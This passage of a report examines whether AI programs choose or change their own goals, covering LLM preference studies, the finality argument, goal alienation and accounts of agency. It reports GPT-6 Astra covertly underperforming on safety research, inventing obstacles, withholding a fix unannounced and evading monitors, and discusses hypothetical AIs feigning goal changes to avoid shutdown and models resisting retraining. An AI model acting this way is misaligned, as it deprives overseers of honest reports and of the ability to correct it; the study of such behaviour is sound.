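where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 2 and the property rights have 1, each with a spread of 1. The formula gives Φ(1/1.41), or about 0.76, so the model should choose the parrot 76% of the time. If one set of numbers predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are consistent.

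Larger models were more consistent. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

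Developers probably did not intend some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attributed to overlapping training data. If they are right, the models acquired a ranking of outcomes that nobody wrote and that the models themselves did not choose.

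Two replies question how meaningful these rankings are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a clean river to a new library should also prefer a clean river full of fish to the library. They took 100 of the original outcomes, added three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improved.

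GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. These scores do not show that the preferences are arbitrary, because the test is strict and counts a single small dip across seven versions as a failure. The smaller model's higher scores are evidence against the idea that consistency simply grows with a model's size.

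Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, again found consistent rankings. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of the others. They then tested whether the rankings affected anything else the models did. Seven models wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would supposedly fund either an outcome the model ranked highly or one it ranked low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

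Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models had room to improve, since urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. They did somewhat worse when the money would go to a harmful cause, so they did not ignore the stakes entirely.

By the test with the mouse and the cheese, ranking an outcome highly did not make it a goal of the models' writing. The models may still act on their preferences elsewhere, for example when they choose directly between two options, as in the museum fire question. A model can therefore have a consistent rule for ranking far more outcomes than any designer could list, and still not pursue the outcomes it ranks highest.

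### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Research is a harder test of judgement because an experiment can turn out to be a waste of time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip.

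The main measure is how much computing time the Researcher needed:

compute multiplier = chip hours the best expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The highest multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

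The models succeeded mostly by combining and adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so the models and the experts did not differ in this respect under these conditions. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

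On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not faced this harder version, and with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, some of the models' skill at choosing experiments depends on someone else defining success.

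In every case, people had already chosen the problem, so each experiment was a subgoal, and the score was the standard for choosing it. Jaffe and Sherburn state that they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

Other tests come closer to measuring how well models choose problems. In *rTaste* (2026), models propose five cheap experiments, predict their results and rank them before any of them runs. By the benchmark's standards, about three in five of the experiments from the four larger models were good, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research proposals with what people working in the same field went on to publish in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, the models fell well short of the human researchers. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the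 gap.

This comparison somewhat favours people because it uses human researchers' choices as the standard, so a model would get no credit for an excellent idea that nobody pursued. Still, if the models' judgement were as good as the field's, their choices would probably overlap more with the researchers'. The models seem to be better at deciding how to investigate a question than at choosing one.

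### Breadth without choice, and choice without breadth

Breadth most clearly helps by enlarging the goal space. A language model can propose slicing a potato or inventing a negative pheromone without anyone having defined those goals for it. Breadth also seems to improve judgement. OMNI provides the most direct evidence of this, because the learner was the same with and without the language model. This supports the weaker claim about general intelligence, that narrow programs choose less well in situations their designers didn't foresee.

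Comparisons between language models provide weaker evidence, because larger models usually have more skill as well as more breadth, and developers train them differently. A fairer test would take two judges with equal skill in one domain, only one of which has any knowledge of other domains, and compare them in an unfamiliar domain.

None of these results supports the stronger claim that a program needs broad abilities to choose goals at all. AM chose its own tasks although it worked only on elementary mathematics, and in OMNI's experiments, the agent without a language model picked every task it practised and learned 55 of them. Broad abilities also do not guarantee that a program will choose goals. Gemma 3 12B can discuss hospital rotas and city budgets, but in 180 open-ended runs it produced no document and set itself no task.

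## Changing a final goal

Most of the programs described so far chose goals to serve something that stayed fixed while they ran, such as a scoring rule or a preference for learning progress. The strongest kind of choice would be to replace the final goal, as the warehouse robot would if it stopped trying to ship orders and tried to keep the warehouse quiet instead. According to a well-known argument, no rational agent would make such a change. If so, general intelligence can't be what makes the choice possible, because a rational agent would refuse it whether its abilities were broad or narrow.

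### The finality argument

The AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have all defended versions of the argument. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls it the "finality argument" and rejects it. It goes like this:

1. A rational agent has a final goal, and it chooses the action that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Changing the final goal is an action like any other. When the agent considers it, the change has not happened yet, so the agent judges it by the goal it has now.
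3. An agent that no longer has a goal will do less to achieve it.
4. The agent therefore expects a change to turn out worse by its current goal, and so it keeps that goal.

Suppose the robot's utility is the number of orders it ships, and it considers changing its objective to "keep the warehouse quiet". With its present objective, it ships 300 orders a day and the warehouse is quiet for 4 hours. With the new one, it would ship 40 orders and the warehouse would be quiet for 20 hours. If it made the change, the owner would have a 10% chance of noticing at once and restoring the old objective.

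| | Expected orders a day | Expected quiet hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the objective | 300 | 4 |
| Change it | 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 300 = 66 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4 = 18.4 |

This robot compares only the figures in the first column, 300 and 66, and keeps its objective. A robot whose objective already included quiet would favour the change. As a human parallel, Yudkowsky says he would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die.

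In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more.

The first premise doesn't hold for every program, since many have several goals and no single function that combines them. Omohundro thinks advanced systems would fix this themselves. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of his talk, he imagines a chess program that also plays draughts and has to decide how much each game matters. A system trying to improve itself would have reason to settle such questions, and it could record the answers in a utility function. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expects almost all such systems to protect that function from then on.

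People are an obvious counterexample, because they sometimes change what they live for. A woman who has worked for decades for a political cause may give it up for her family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution and upbringing leave people with many competing motives, so she never had a single final goal to change, whereas an engineer can give a machine one.

This reply lets a defender of the argument answer any case in which an agent gives up a final goal, by saying that the goal wasn't really final or that the agent wasn't really rational. But the argument then describes an ideal agent, and it is no longer clear which actual programs it applies to.

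### When changing the goal serves the goal

The third premise is false in some situations, as Bostrom and Omohundro acknowledge. Other agents may treat an agent better if it has different goals. An agent may also want certain goals, such as compassionate ones, or it may save memory by deleting a part of its utility function that it will hardly ever need. Bostrom also gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even though they don't yet.

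Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, describe a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paper clips. Its programmers become afraid of it and may switch it off. The AI rewrites its utility function to give their wishes equal weight, because it will make more paper clips if it stays on.

The same calculation can apply to the warehouse robot. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the owner will scrap a robot whose only objective is to ship orders. If the robot keeps that objective, its expected output is 0.4 × 300 = 120 orders a day. If its objective also included staff safety, it would ship 200 orders a day and the owner would certainly keep it. By its current objective, 200 orders are better than 120, so the robot should change its objective.

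Acting more carefully while keeping its old objective may not be enough to save the robot, because the owner may not trust it to stay careful once the danger of the scrapyard has passed. Miller and colleagues point out that changing the objective is likely to benefit the robot only if others can see at least part of its utility function, since otherwise it would do better to pretend it had changed.

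A series of such changes can lead to a bad outcome under the original goal. In another of their examples, an AI that wants paper clips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and each agrees to give both products half weight. They then meet a third AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paper clips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose that war would leave 100 of each product, and that giving in would leave 300 thumbtacks and no paper clips. With half weight on each, war is worth 100 and giving in is worth 150, so they give in. The first AI now hates paper clips, although each change was correct under the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later change that was worse under its original goal.

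Gallow gives an even simpler case in *Instrumental Divergence*. An agent has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. If the agent protects its goal by never pressing the left button, it achieves nothing, but if it does press the left button, its goal keeps switching and half of all its presses are on the left. A short program that knows only about the two buttons could work this out. So a narrow program can change its final goal and be right to do so by the finality argument's own standards.

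Gallow also asks how often an agent with randomly chosen desires would keep them. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or change its desires so that it will choose A. It may also care what its desires are. There are three possible outcomes, and the agent will change its desires only if it likes "change and get A" best. If the values of the three outcomes come independently from the same distribution, that happens one time in three, so the agent keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow concludes that rational agents have a bias towards keeping their desires in a great many decisions, which is weaker than the claim that they never change them.

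### Totschnig's reply

In each of these cases, the agent uses its old goal to choose the new one. The philosopher Totschnig argues that a general AI could also give up a goal because it no longer considered the goal worth pursuing. He rejects the assumption that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes about the world.

Totschnig's first argument is that an agent's beliefs determine what its goal means. Bostrom imagines an AI that has the goal of making paper clips and turns the whole universe into them. But once there is no paper left and nobody to clip it, it is debatable whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip. If the AI decides that it isn't, it will stop long before it has converted the whole universe. An engineer could try to avoid this by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may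 turn out to be wrong. An AI might one day find its instructions as puzzling as we would find an order to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released.

A defender of the finality argument can say that such an AI has kept its goal and has only learned what the goal involves. A collector who throws out a forged Roman coin still wants to own real ones. Totschnig accepts that the goal may stay the same in name. He argues that because nobody could predict how the AI would interpret the goal, the AI would in practice be deciding on its own goal. Unpredictability seems too weak a test of whether an AI decides on its own goal, though, since a program that acts at random is also unpredictable.

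The meaning of a goal can also change without a general understanding of the world. Suppose the robot's objective is to ship undamaged goods, and it learns what counts as damage from labelled photographs. After a month of customer returns, it starts to treat dented tins as damaged and stops shipping them. The wording of its objective hasn't changed, but the robot now aims at a different result, and it has learned only about parcels. Broader understanding would make larger shifts possible.

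Totschnig's second argument concerns whether a goal is valid, and he considers it the stronger of the two:

1. An AI with human-level abilities would have a general understanding of the world, including its own design and history.
2. It would therefore understand what goals are. In Totschnig's view, a goal has a claim on an agent only if it furthers some value or principle.
3. It would realise that a goal without such support gives it no reason to act.
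4. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised, whatever goal its designers had given it.

Philosophers disagree about where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual will. He argues that whichever is correct, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

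A self-driving car can't learn about anything outside road traffic, so it will never discover anything that makes driving people safely to their destinations seem pointless. If Totschnig is right, general understanding is what allows an agent to question its final goal. His argument is the clearest case for saying that a full choice of goals requires general intelligence. He thinks it means we should neither fear an AI that makes paper clips forever nor hope for one that always obeys us.

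### From understanding to motivation

Both sides accept that a human-level AI would have a general understanding of the world. The second step is more doubtful. If a goal needs the support of a value, then furthering that value was the agent's final goal, and the goal its designers gave it was only a subgoal. A robot that ships orders because this helps people has helping people as its final goal. If it stops shipping orders when they no longer help anyone, it has only changed a subgoal, and the finality argument applies again to the goal of helping people. If the value needs no further support, it is unclear why a final goal should need any.

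The most doubtful step is the last one, from seeing that a goal lacks support to giving it up. People can understand a norm without following it. An anthropologist may know exactly why a village forbids eating eels and still eat them at home. Bostrom cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a belief can't make anyone act without a desire, but Bostrom's position doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

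Totschnig could answer that his argument is about an agent's judgment of its own goal, whereas the anthropologist is studying other people's rules. It would be strange to conclude that one's own goal is worthless and carry on pursuing it. People who reach that conclusion often change direction, although many people spend hours on things they consider a waste of time. In a program, an engineer can decide whether the conclusion changes the goal. Suppose the robot has a language model that can discuss the robot's purpose and a separate planner designed to ship as many orders as possible. The language model may conclude that shipping kettles is pointless, but if the planner doesn't use its conclusions, the robot will go on shipping them. If an engineer adds one line of code that lets those conclusions replace the planner's objective, the robot will change its goal. The language model is equally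 broad in both cases, so its breadth can't explain the difference.

Zhou and Ackerman found that language models wrote no better when working toward outcomes they ranked highly, which also suggests that judging something valuable is different from being motivated by it.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he distinguishes it from a richer idea of rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

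In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control requires *general* intelligence, while the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal requires only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. They conclude that the two claims can't support the same argument.

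The term "general intelligence" is similarly ambiguous in Totschnig's case. If it includes the ability to judge one's own goals and act on that judgment, then revising a final goal for a reason requires general intelligence simply by definition. If it means competence across most cognitive tasks, a generally intelligent system could write an excellent essay on which goals are worth pursuing without ever judging its own goals.

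### Agents that reason imperfectly

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's article, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) rejects the finality argument on the more practical ground that it assumes an agent that predicts the results of its actions perfectly. No such agent can exist, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. The robot might install an update to improve its gripper without predicting that the update would also replace its objective.

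An agent might change its goal deliberately. Working out the best possible action takes time, so many programs settle for one that is good enough. Suppose the robot accepts the first plan it finds that it expects to ship at least 250 orders a day. That plan is to adopt a new objective that counts quiet hours as well as orders, and the robot predicts it would then ship 260 orders a day. It adopts the new objective without checking whether it would ship more with the old one.

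If Dennis is right, limited abilities can make an agent more likely to change its final goal, which is almost the opposite of what Totschnig predicts. An accidental change is hardly a choice, however. The robot that settles for 260 orders does choose, but it has no reason to prefer the new objective to the old one.

Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. She imagines an AI whose permanent goal is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until it judges the world has enough, then turns to something else people need. She expects many people would call this AI fully autonomous. In this report's terms, the AI chooses subgoals, as McKenney and Ruml's navy ship did when it began to patrol, but from a far larger range.

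Some narrow programs already check decisions against values. One of Dennis's examples is an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target if attacking it would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. A later system can also direct a program to consider options it had left out. So far, such values have mostly limited how a program pursues its goal, but Dennis sees no reason in principle why they couldn't also lead it to adopt a new one.

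### Three lines of code

A program can change its final goal with much less machinery than this. Suppose the warehouse robot follows three instructions:

1. At midnight, draw a whole number from 1 to 100.
2. If the number is 1, pick an objective at random from "ship orders", "keep the warehouse quiet" and "save electricity".
3. Pursue the current objective until the next midnight.

Each night, the robot has a 1/100 × 2/3, or 1 in 150, chance of ending up with a different objective, so its objective changes about every five months on average. Each objective is a final goal while it lasts, because the robot doesn't pursue it for the sake of anything else. The test with the mouse and the cheese would confirm the change. Once its objective is to stay quiet, the robot will choose a different route if a stretch of floor starts to creak, but it will ignore a new order.

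The finality argument doesn't apply to this robot, because the robot never uses its objective to evaluate the midnight draw. If it could read and edit its own program, it would have a reason to delete the first two instructions, since changing its objective would reduce the number of orders it ships. Understanding itself better would therefore make this robot less likely to change its final goal.

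The robot has no reason for the change. When the number 1 comes up, it doesn't compare quiet with shipping or find anything wrong with shipping. General abilities wouldn't supply a reason. The best language model available, given the same three instructions, would pursue each objective far more skilfully but switch between them just as arbitrarily.

It is easier to give the robot something like a reason while keeping it narrow. Suppose the robot counts injuries to staff and replaces its final goal, "ship orders", with "keep the aisles safe" if there are more than five in a month. It gives up its final goal in response to evidence of harm, although it knows only what happens in the warehouse. Totschnig could object that the robot is only following an engineer's rule, and so has valued safety all along. But if an agent's values must support any goal it adopts, the same objection applies to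 a general AI. Whether following such a rule amounts to acting on a reason is a further question.

Breadth affects what the robot can take into account. It can respond to injuries because someone gave it a way to count them. It couldn't discover that a product it ships is poisoning children in another country, whereas a general system might read about this and see why it matters. So general understanding seems to help a system revise its final goal well, but a narrow program can replace its final goal without that understanding.

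### Goals that outlast their purpose

A program can also acquire a new final goal gradually, without a rule for swapping objectives. The computer scientist Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to work with too little knowledge and too little computing power, which he regards as the normal situation of any intelligent system. *The self-organization of goals*, part of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, describes how it handles goals:

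1. People give NARS its original goals. Each goal is a statement that NARS tries to make true.
2. NARS uses its beliefs to derive further goals. If it has goal A and believes that B would help to bring about A, it can derive B.
3. It doesn't pursue B immediately. It first adjusts B's "desire-value", which measures how desirable B is according to all the goals it has considered.
4. If B's desire-value is high enough, B becomes a goal. When goals conflict, the one with the higher desire-value wins.
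5. NARS then treats B independently and doesn't permanently keep the link to A.

Suppose the warehouse robot worked this way. Its original goal is to ship orders, and it believes that clear aisles speed up shipping, so it derives the goal of keeping the aisles clear. Later, the owner installs an overhead conveyor and the aisles no longer matter. If the robot had kept the link between the two goals, it could infer that clearing the aisles no longer served a purpose. Without that link, it may keep clearing them, and may even spend so much time on it that it ships fewer orders. Wang calls this "goal alienation". The idea builds on "functional autonomy", the psychologist Gordon Allport's term for motives that become independent of their origins.

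Wang has two reasons for letting derived goals become independent. Remembering where every goal came from would use resources the system needs for other things. A derived goal may also become useful again, or serve some other goal, after the original one is gone. He argues that much of what people value arose in the same way. They enjoy games and music for their own sake, even if these once served some other end. He thinks this goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system. In his view, a program that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer.

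The claim that alienation is inevitable seems too strong. A program with enough memory could record which goal each subgoal serves and recheck the connection when its beliefs change. But a designer might accept some alienation because resources are limited, as Wang points out. Bostrom similarly allows that an agent might discard part of its utility function to save storage.

NARS is a middle case between a random switch and Totschnig's reflective AI. At first the robot had a good reason to clear the aisles, but clearing them became a final goal only because the robot lost track of that reason. This doesn't take general intelligence. Wang intends NARS to be general-purpose, but the same process could occur in a program that had information only about aisles and orders. The process also makes a system harder to control, because its eventual goals depend on its experience as well as on the goals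 people gave it.

### A model with ethical doubts

Totschnig predicted that a general AI would not pursue just any goal people gave it, and a recent finding seems at first to support him. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", a report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary requirements to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a blog post that quotes the report, adds that OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misbehaviour.

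The researchers then built pairs of programming tasks from the same code. They changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, records how the gap shrank as the researchers left out more of the results:

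| Results left out | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| open refusals | 5 |
| also those where Astra's written reasoning stated an intention to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| also those where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

In one case, the researchers were training a model to evade monitoring. Astra reasoned that fixing a piece of code might help the experiment, so it withheld the fix and didn't tell them.

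Astra, a general system, appears to have held back on an assigned task because of its values, but nothing in the study indicates that it changed a final goal. An agent with permanently fixed values would also avoid tasks that conflicted with them, so the result fits the finality argument as well as it fits Totschnig's.

It is also uncertain whether the doubts caused the poor work. The two tend to occur together in the table, but a third factor could have produced both. OpenAI did not establish the exact cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders used in that training rated secretly withholding help above both open refusal and full cooperation. The gap disappeared when the researchers subtracted the effect of one training dataset from the finished model, but other experiments did not show that this dataset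 alone could explain it. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI regards excessive caution as the simplest explanation, and it found no evidence that Astra was following a strategy to obstruct safety research.

If training rewarded Astra for quietly doing less, its behaviour may be a learned habit rather than a conclusion about which goals are valid. Being general-purpose doesn't explain the behaviour by itself either, since GPT-5.6 Sol is also a general-purpose model. In other tests, language models that expected retraining to change their values have acted to keep them, which is closer to what the finality argument predicts.

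Totschnig's view would have better support if a model used reasoning to reject one of its final goals, adopted a new one that its training had not rewarded, and kept to it in unrelated situations. To find out whether this depended on general intelligence, researchers would also have to test narrow programs that could review and replace their objectives.

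## What it means for a program to care about something

The warehouse robot that gave up shipping orders after too many injuries changed its final goal, but most people would hesitate to say that it cared about the staff. This hesitation seems to explain much of the resistance to the idea that programs choose goals. A critic may grant that a program can rank, generate and replace goals, but still object that it never decides what to care about, because nothing matters to it.

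Whether the critic is right depends on what caring requires. By a functional standard, a system cares about something if that thing steadily guides what the system chooses and learns. A reflective standard also requires the system to have desires about its own desires. A rational standard requires it to act for coherent reasons, and a biological standard requires that it can be harmed or cease to exist.

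### Guiding choice and learning

A thermostat's setting steadily guides its behaviour, but the thermostat doesn't learn. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that only something that has learned can act. Suppose a bird pecks at things and finds that red pellets taste good. Part of its visual system responds to red pellets, and learning connects that response to pecking. From then on, the bird pecks because its visual system indicates a red pellet, and Dretske counts this pecking as an action.

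Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks this is too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned in a similar way to label pictures of pandas "panda", but it doesn't pursue anything. In training, it was shown the right answer after each picture, and its answers didn't affect which picture came next. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, was never shown the right move. It received only the screen and the change in the score, and its moves affected what appeared next. To play well, it had to learn moves that earn no points themselves but make it possible to score later.

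DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose the warehouse robot learns this way, with γ set to 0.9. Every estimate starts at 0, and each adjustment closes half the gap. The robot can take a box from a low shelf, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Or it can fetch a ladder for no reward and then take a crate from the top shelf for a reward of 10.

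1. The robot fetches the ladder and earns nothing, so its estimate for fetching the ladder stays at 0.
2. It takes the crate. The gap is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for taking the crate rises to 5.
3. The next time it fetches the ladder, the gap is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for fetching the ladder rises to 2.25.
4. Its estimate for the low shelf can never exceed 1, so it now prefers the ladder.

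For Butlin, a system is an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to over a series of interactions. He offers this as an account of minimal agency, the most basic difference between things that act and things that don't. It gives some unexpected results:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | no | its answers do not affect its later inputs |
| DQN | yes | it learns which actions lead to later rewards |
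| DQN after its training has stopped for good | yes | its actions still result from that learning |
| A network that learned to copy a reinforcement learner's moves from examples | no | it learned only to match the answers it received |
| A planner whose programmer supplied its model of the world | no | it does not learn |
| A language model trained only to predict the next word | no | in training, its outputs do not affect its later inputs |

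The copy can behave exactly like the original, so the difference between them is their history. Butlin compares this to biology, where a heart's function is to pump blood because of how hearts evolved. Kenton and colleagues' intervention test gives nearly the opposite results, since a look-ahead chess program passes it and a network that has stopped learning fails it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, which also seems to favour the look-ahead program.

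These accounts differ on borderline cases, but none of them requires broad abilities. DQN lost its ability to play one Atari game when it was trained on another, but it is still an agent by Butlin's definition. So a narrow program can fully meet the functional standard. Critics usually object that this standard is too weak because it can't distinguish caring about something from merely wanting it.

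### Wanting to go on wanting

A person may idly want to flick a crumb off the table without caring whether she does. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, explains that she would not mind if the desire disappeared. Someone who cares about a thing wants to keep wanting it. She regards neglecting the desire as a lapse and tries to revive it if it fades.

Caring in this sense requires desires about desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, illustrates this with two drug addicts who always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to stay off the drug. The other also has conflicting desires, but no preference about which one moves him. Frankfurt calls the second man a "wanton", and puts animals and very young children in the same class. A wanton may be excellent at reasoning about how to get what he wants. On this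 view, broad competence isn't enough for caring, although Frankfurt thinks nobody could examine their own motives without some ability to reason.

A program can easily have a rule for ranking its own ranking rules. Suppose the warehouse robot tries "oldest order first" for one week and "nearest shelf first" the next, and a third rule picks whichever shipped more orders. If the totals are 1,900 and 2,050, it picks "nearest shelf first". But both rules serve the goal of shipping orders, so the robot has compared two methods without having evaluated which desire should determine its actions.

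An engineer can get closer to what Frankfurt describes. Suppose the robot learns from experience how much weight to give to staff safety. The weight falls from 10 to 7 because the robot fills fewer orders when it drives carefully, and a nightly check restores it to 10. The robot now strengthens a preference that is fading, and programming it to do this takes only a few lines of code.

It still seems doubtful that the robot cares about safety, and an objection in *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) helps explain why. A desire about a desire is itself only a desire, so a person can be a wanton about that one too. Similarly, the nightly check is just one more rule. If an engineer changed its target from 10 to 2, the robot would lower the weight just as reliably. A second check could guard the first, but the same question would arise about the second.

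Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a person can end it by committing herself so decisively to a desire that no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to ask more questions doesn't explain what makes the desire her own. The robot's series of checks also ends, but only because its programmer didn't write any more.

Watson holds that people judge which courses of action are worth pursuing, and that these judgments can conflict with what motivates them. Their values are the principles and ends they would defend, when thinking calmly, as part of a good life. To meet this standard, the robot would need values it could use to judge whether 10 was the right weight for safety. It lacks this ability to reflect, and adding skills such as cooking and translation wouldn't necessarily provide it.

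In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada identifies a similar limit in programs that learn from rewards. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes can choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because it measures success by that reward. A higher-order reward function could choose among several lower ones, but the higher one would itself be fixed in advance. Giving the agent a larger and more complex world doesn't remove this limit.

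Randomness doesn't solve this problem either. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) imagines a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it. The designer no longer directly determines what the computer does, but it isn't clear that the computer itself is in control.

Sripada allows that such agents can acquire new attachments. Someone may come to love a football team because he enjoys watching it with his father, though he didn't choose to enjoy his father's company. Sripada concludes that no agent of this kind can be truly responsible for its actions, but leaves open whether people are such agents.

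Frankfurt would say that something can care even if its starting point is fixed. Parents, for example, generally can't help loving their children. Nobody could work out what to care about from a completely neutral position, because they would have nothing to judge the options by. Frankfurt thinks people become responsible for their characters by accepting certain desires as their own, whatever caused those desires. But the nightly check meets his standard only if the robot can endorse or reject the preference that the check protects.

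### Acting for coherent reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, think the usual definitions of an autonomous machine leave out rationality. Luck and d'Inverno, for example, require only that a system's goals come from its own motivations. Hooker and Kim worry that a care robot with mere independence might put its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner. Their argument goes as follows:

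1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it, in addition to its physical causes. A mosquito's bite doesn't qualify, because chemistry and biology explain it and it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito thought the matter over. A hiccup doesn't qualify either, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups does.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, though they need not be good reasons.
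3. A reason that justifies an action for one agent justifies it for every agent to whom the reason applies.
4. An agent's reasons are therefore coherent only if it can rationally believe that they would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. Hooker and Kim call this the *generalization principle*.
5. Ethical principles are simply conditions of this kind. Unethical behaviour breaks them, so the agent's reasons can't explain it and it isn't an autonomous action.

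They apply the principle to someone who lies whenever it is convenient. If everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies, so lying would no longer serve its purpose. The principle does allow some lies. When the police came for Anne Frank's family, office workers in the building said they didn't know where the family was. Their purpose was to avoid giving away the hiding place, and they would have achieved it even if everyone lied in such cases and the police believed nobody.

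To meet this standard, a program has to identify its real reason for an action. Suppose a self-driving ambulance has separate rules that each allow it to use its siren on non-emergency trips between particular places at particular times. Each rule applies so rarely that drivers would still give way if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason for all the rules is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren to save time, drivers would start to ignore sirens.

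The ambulance must therefore predict how drivers would react. That takes knowledge of traffic, but not of medicine or music. Hooker and Kim think that machines may meet their standard only in limited domains, such as driving or household chores, and that they need no feelings to do so. So even on this demanding account, a narrow program could in principle be autonomous. But today's programs often lack reasons for what they do. Hooker and Kim regard the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it.

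Others require less for a system to count as acting on reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead do something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". A warehouse robot that learned a map and compared routes on it could qualify. The intentional stance is even more permissive, letting an observer attribute reasons to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

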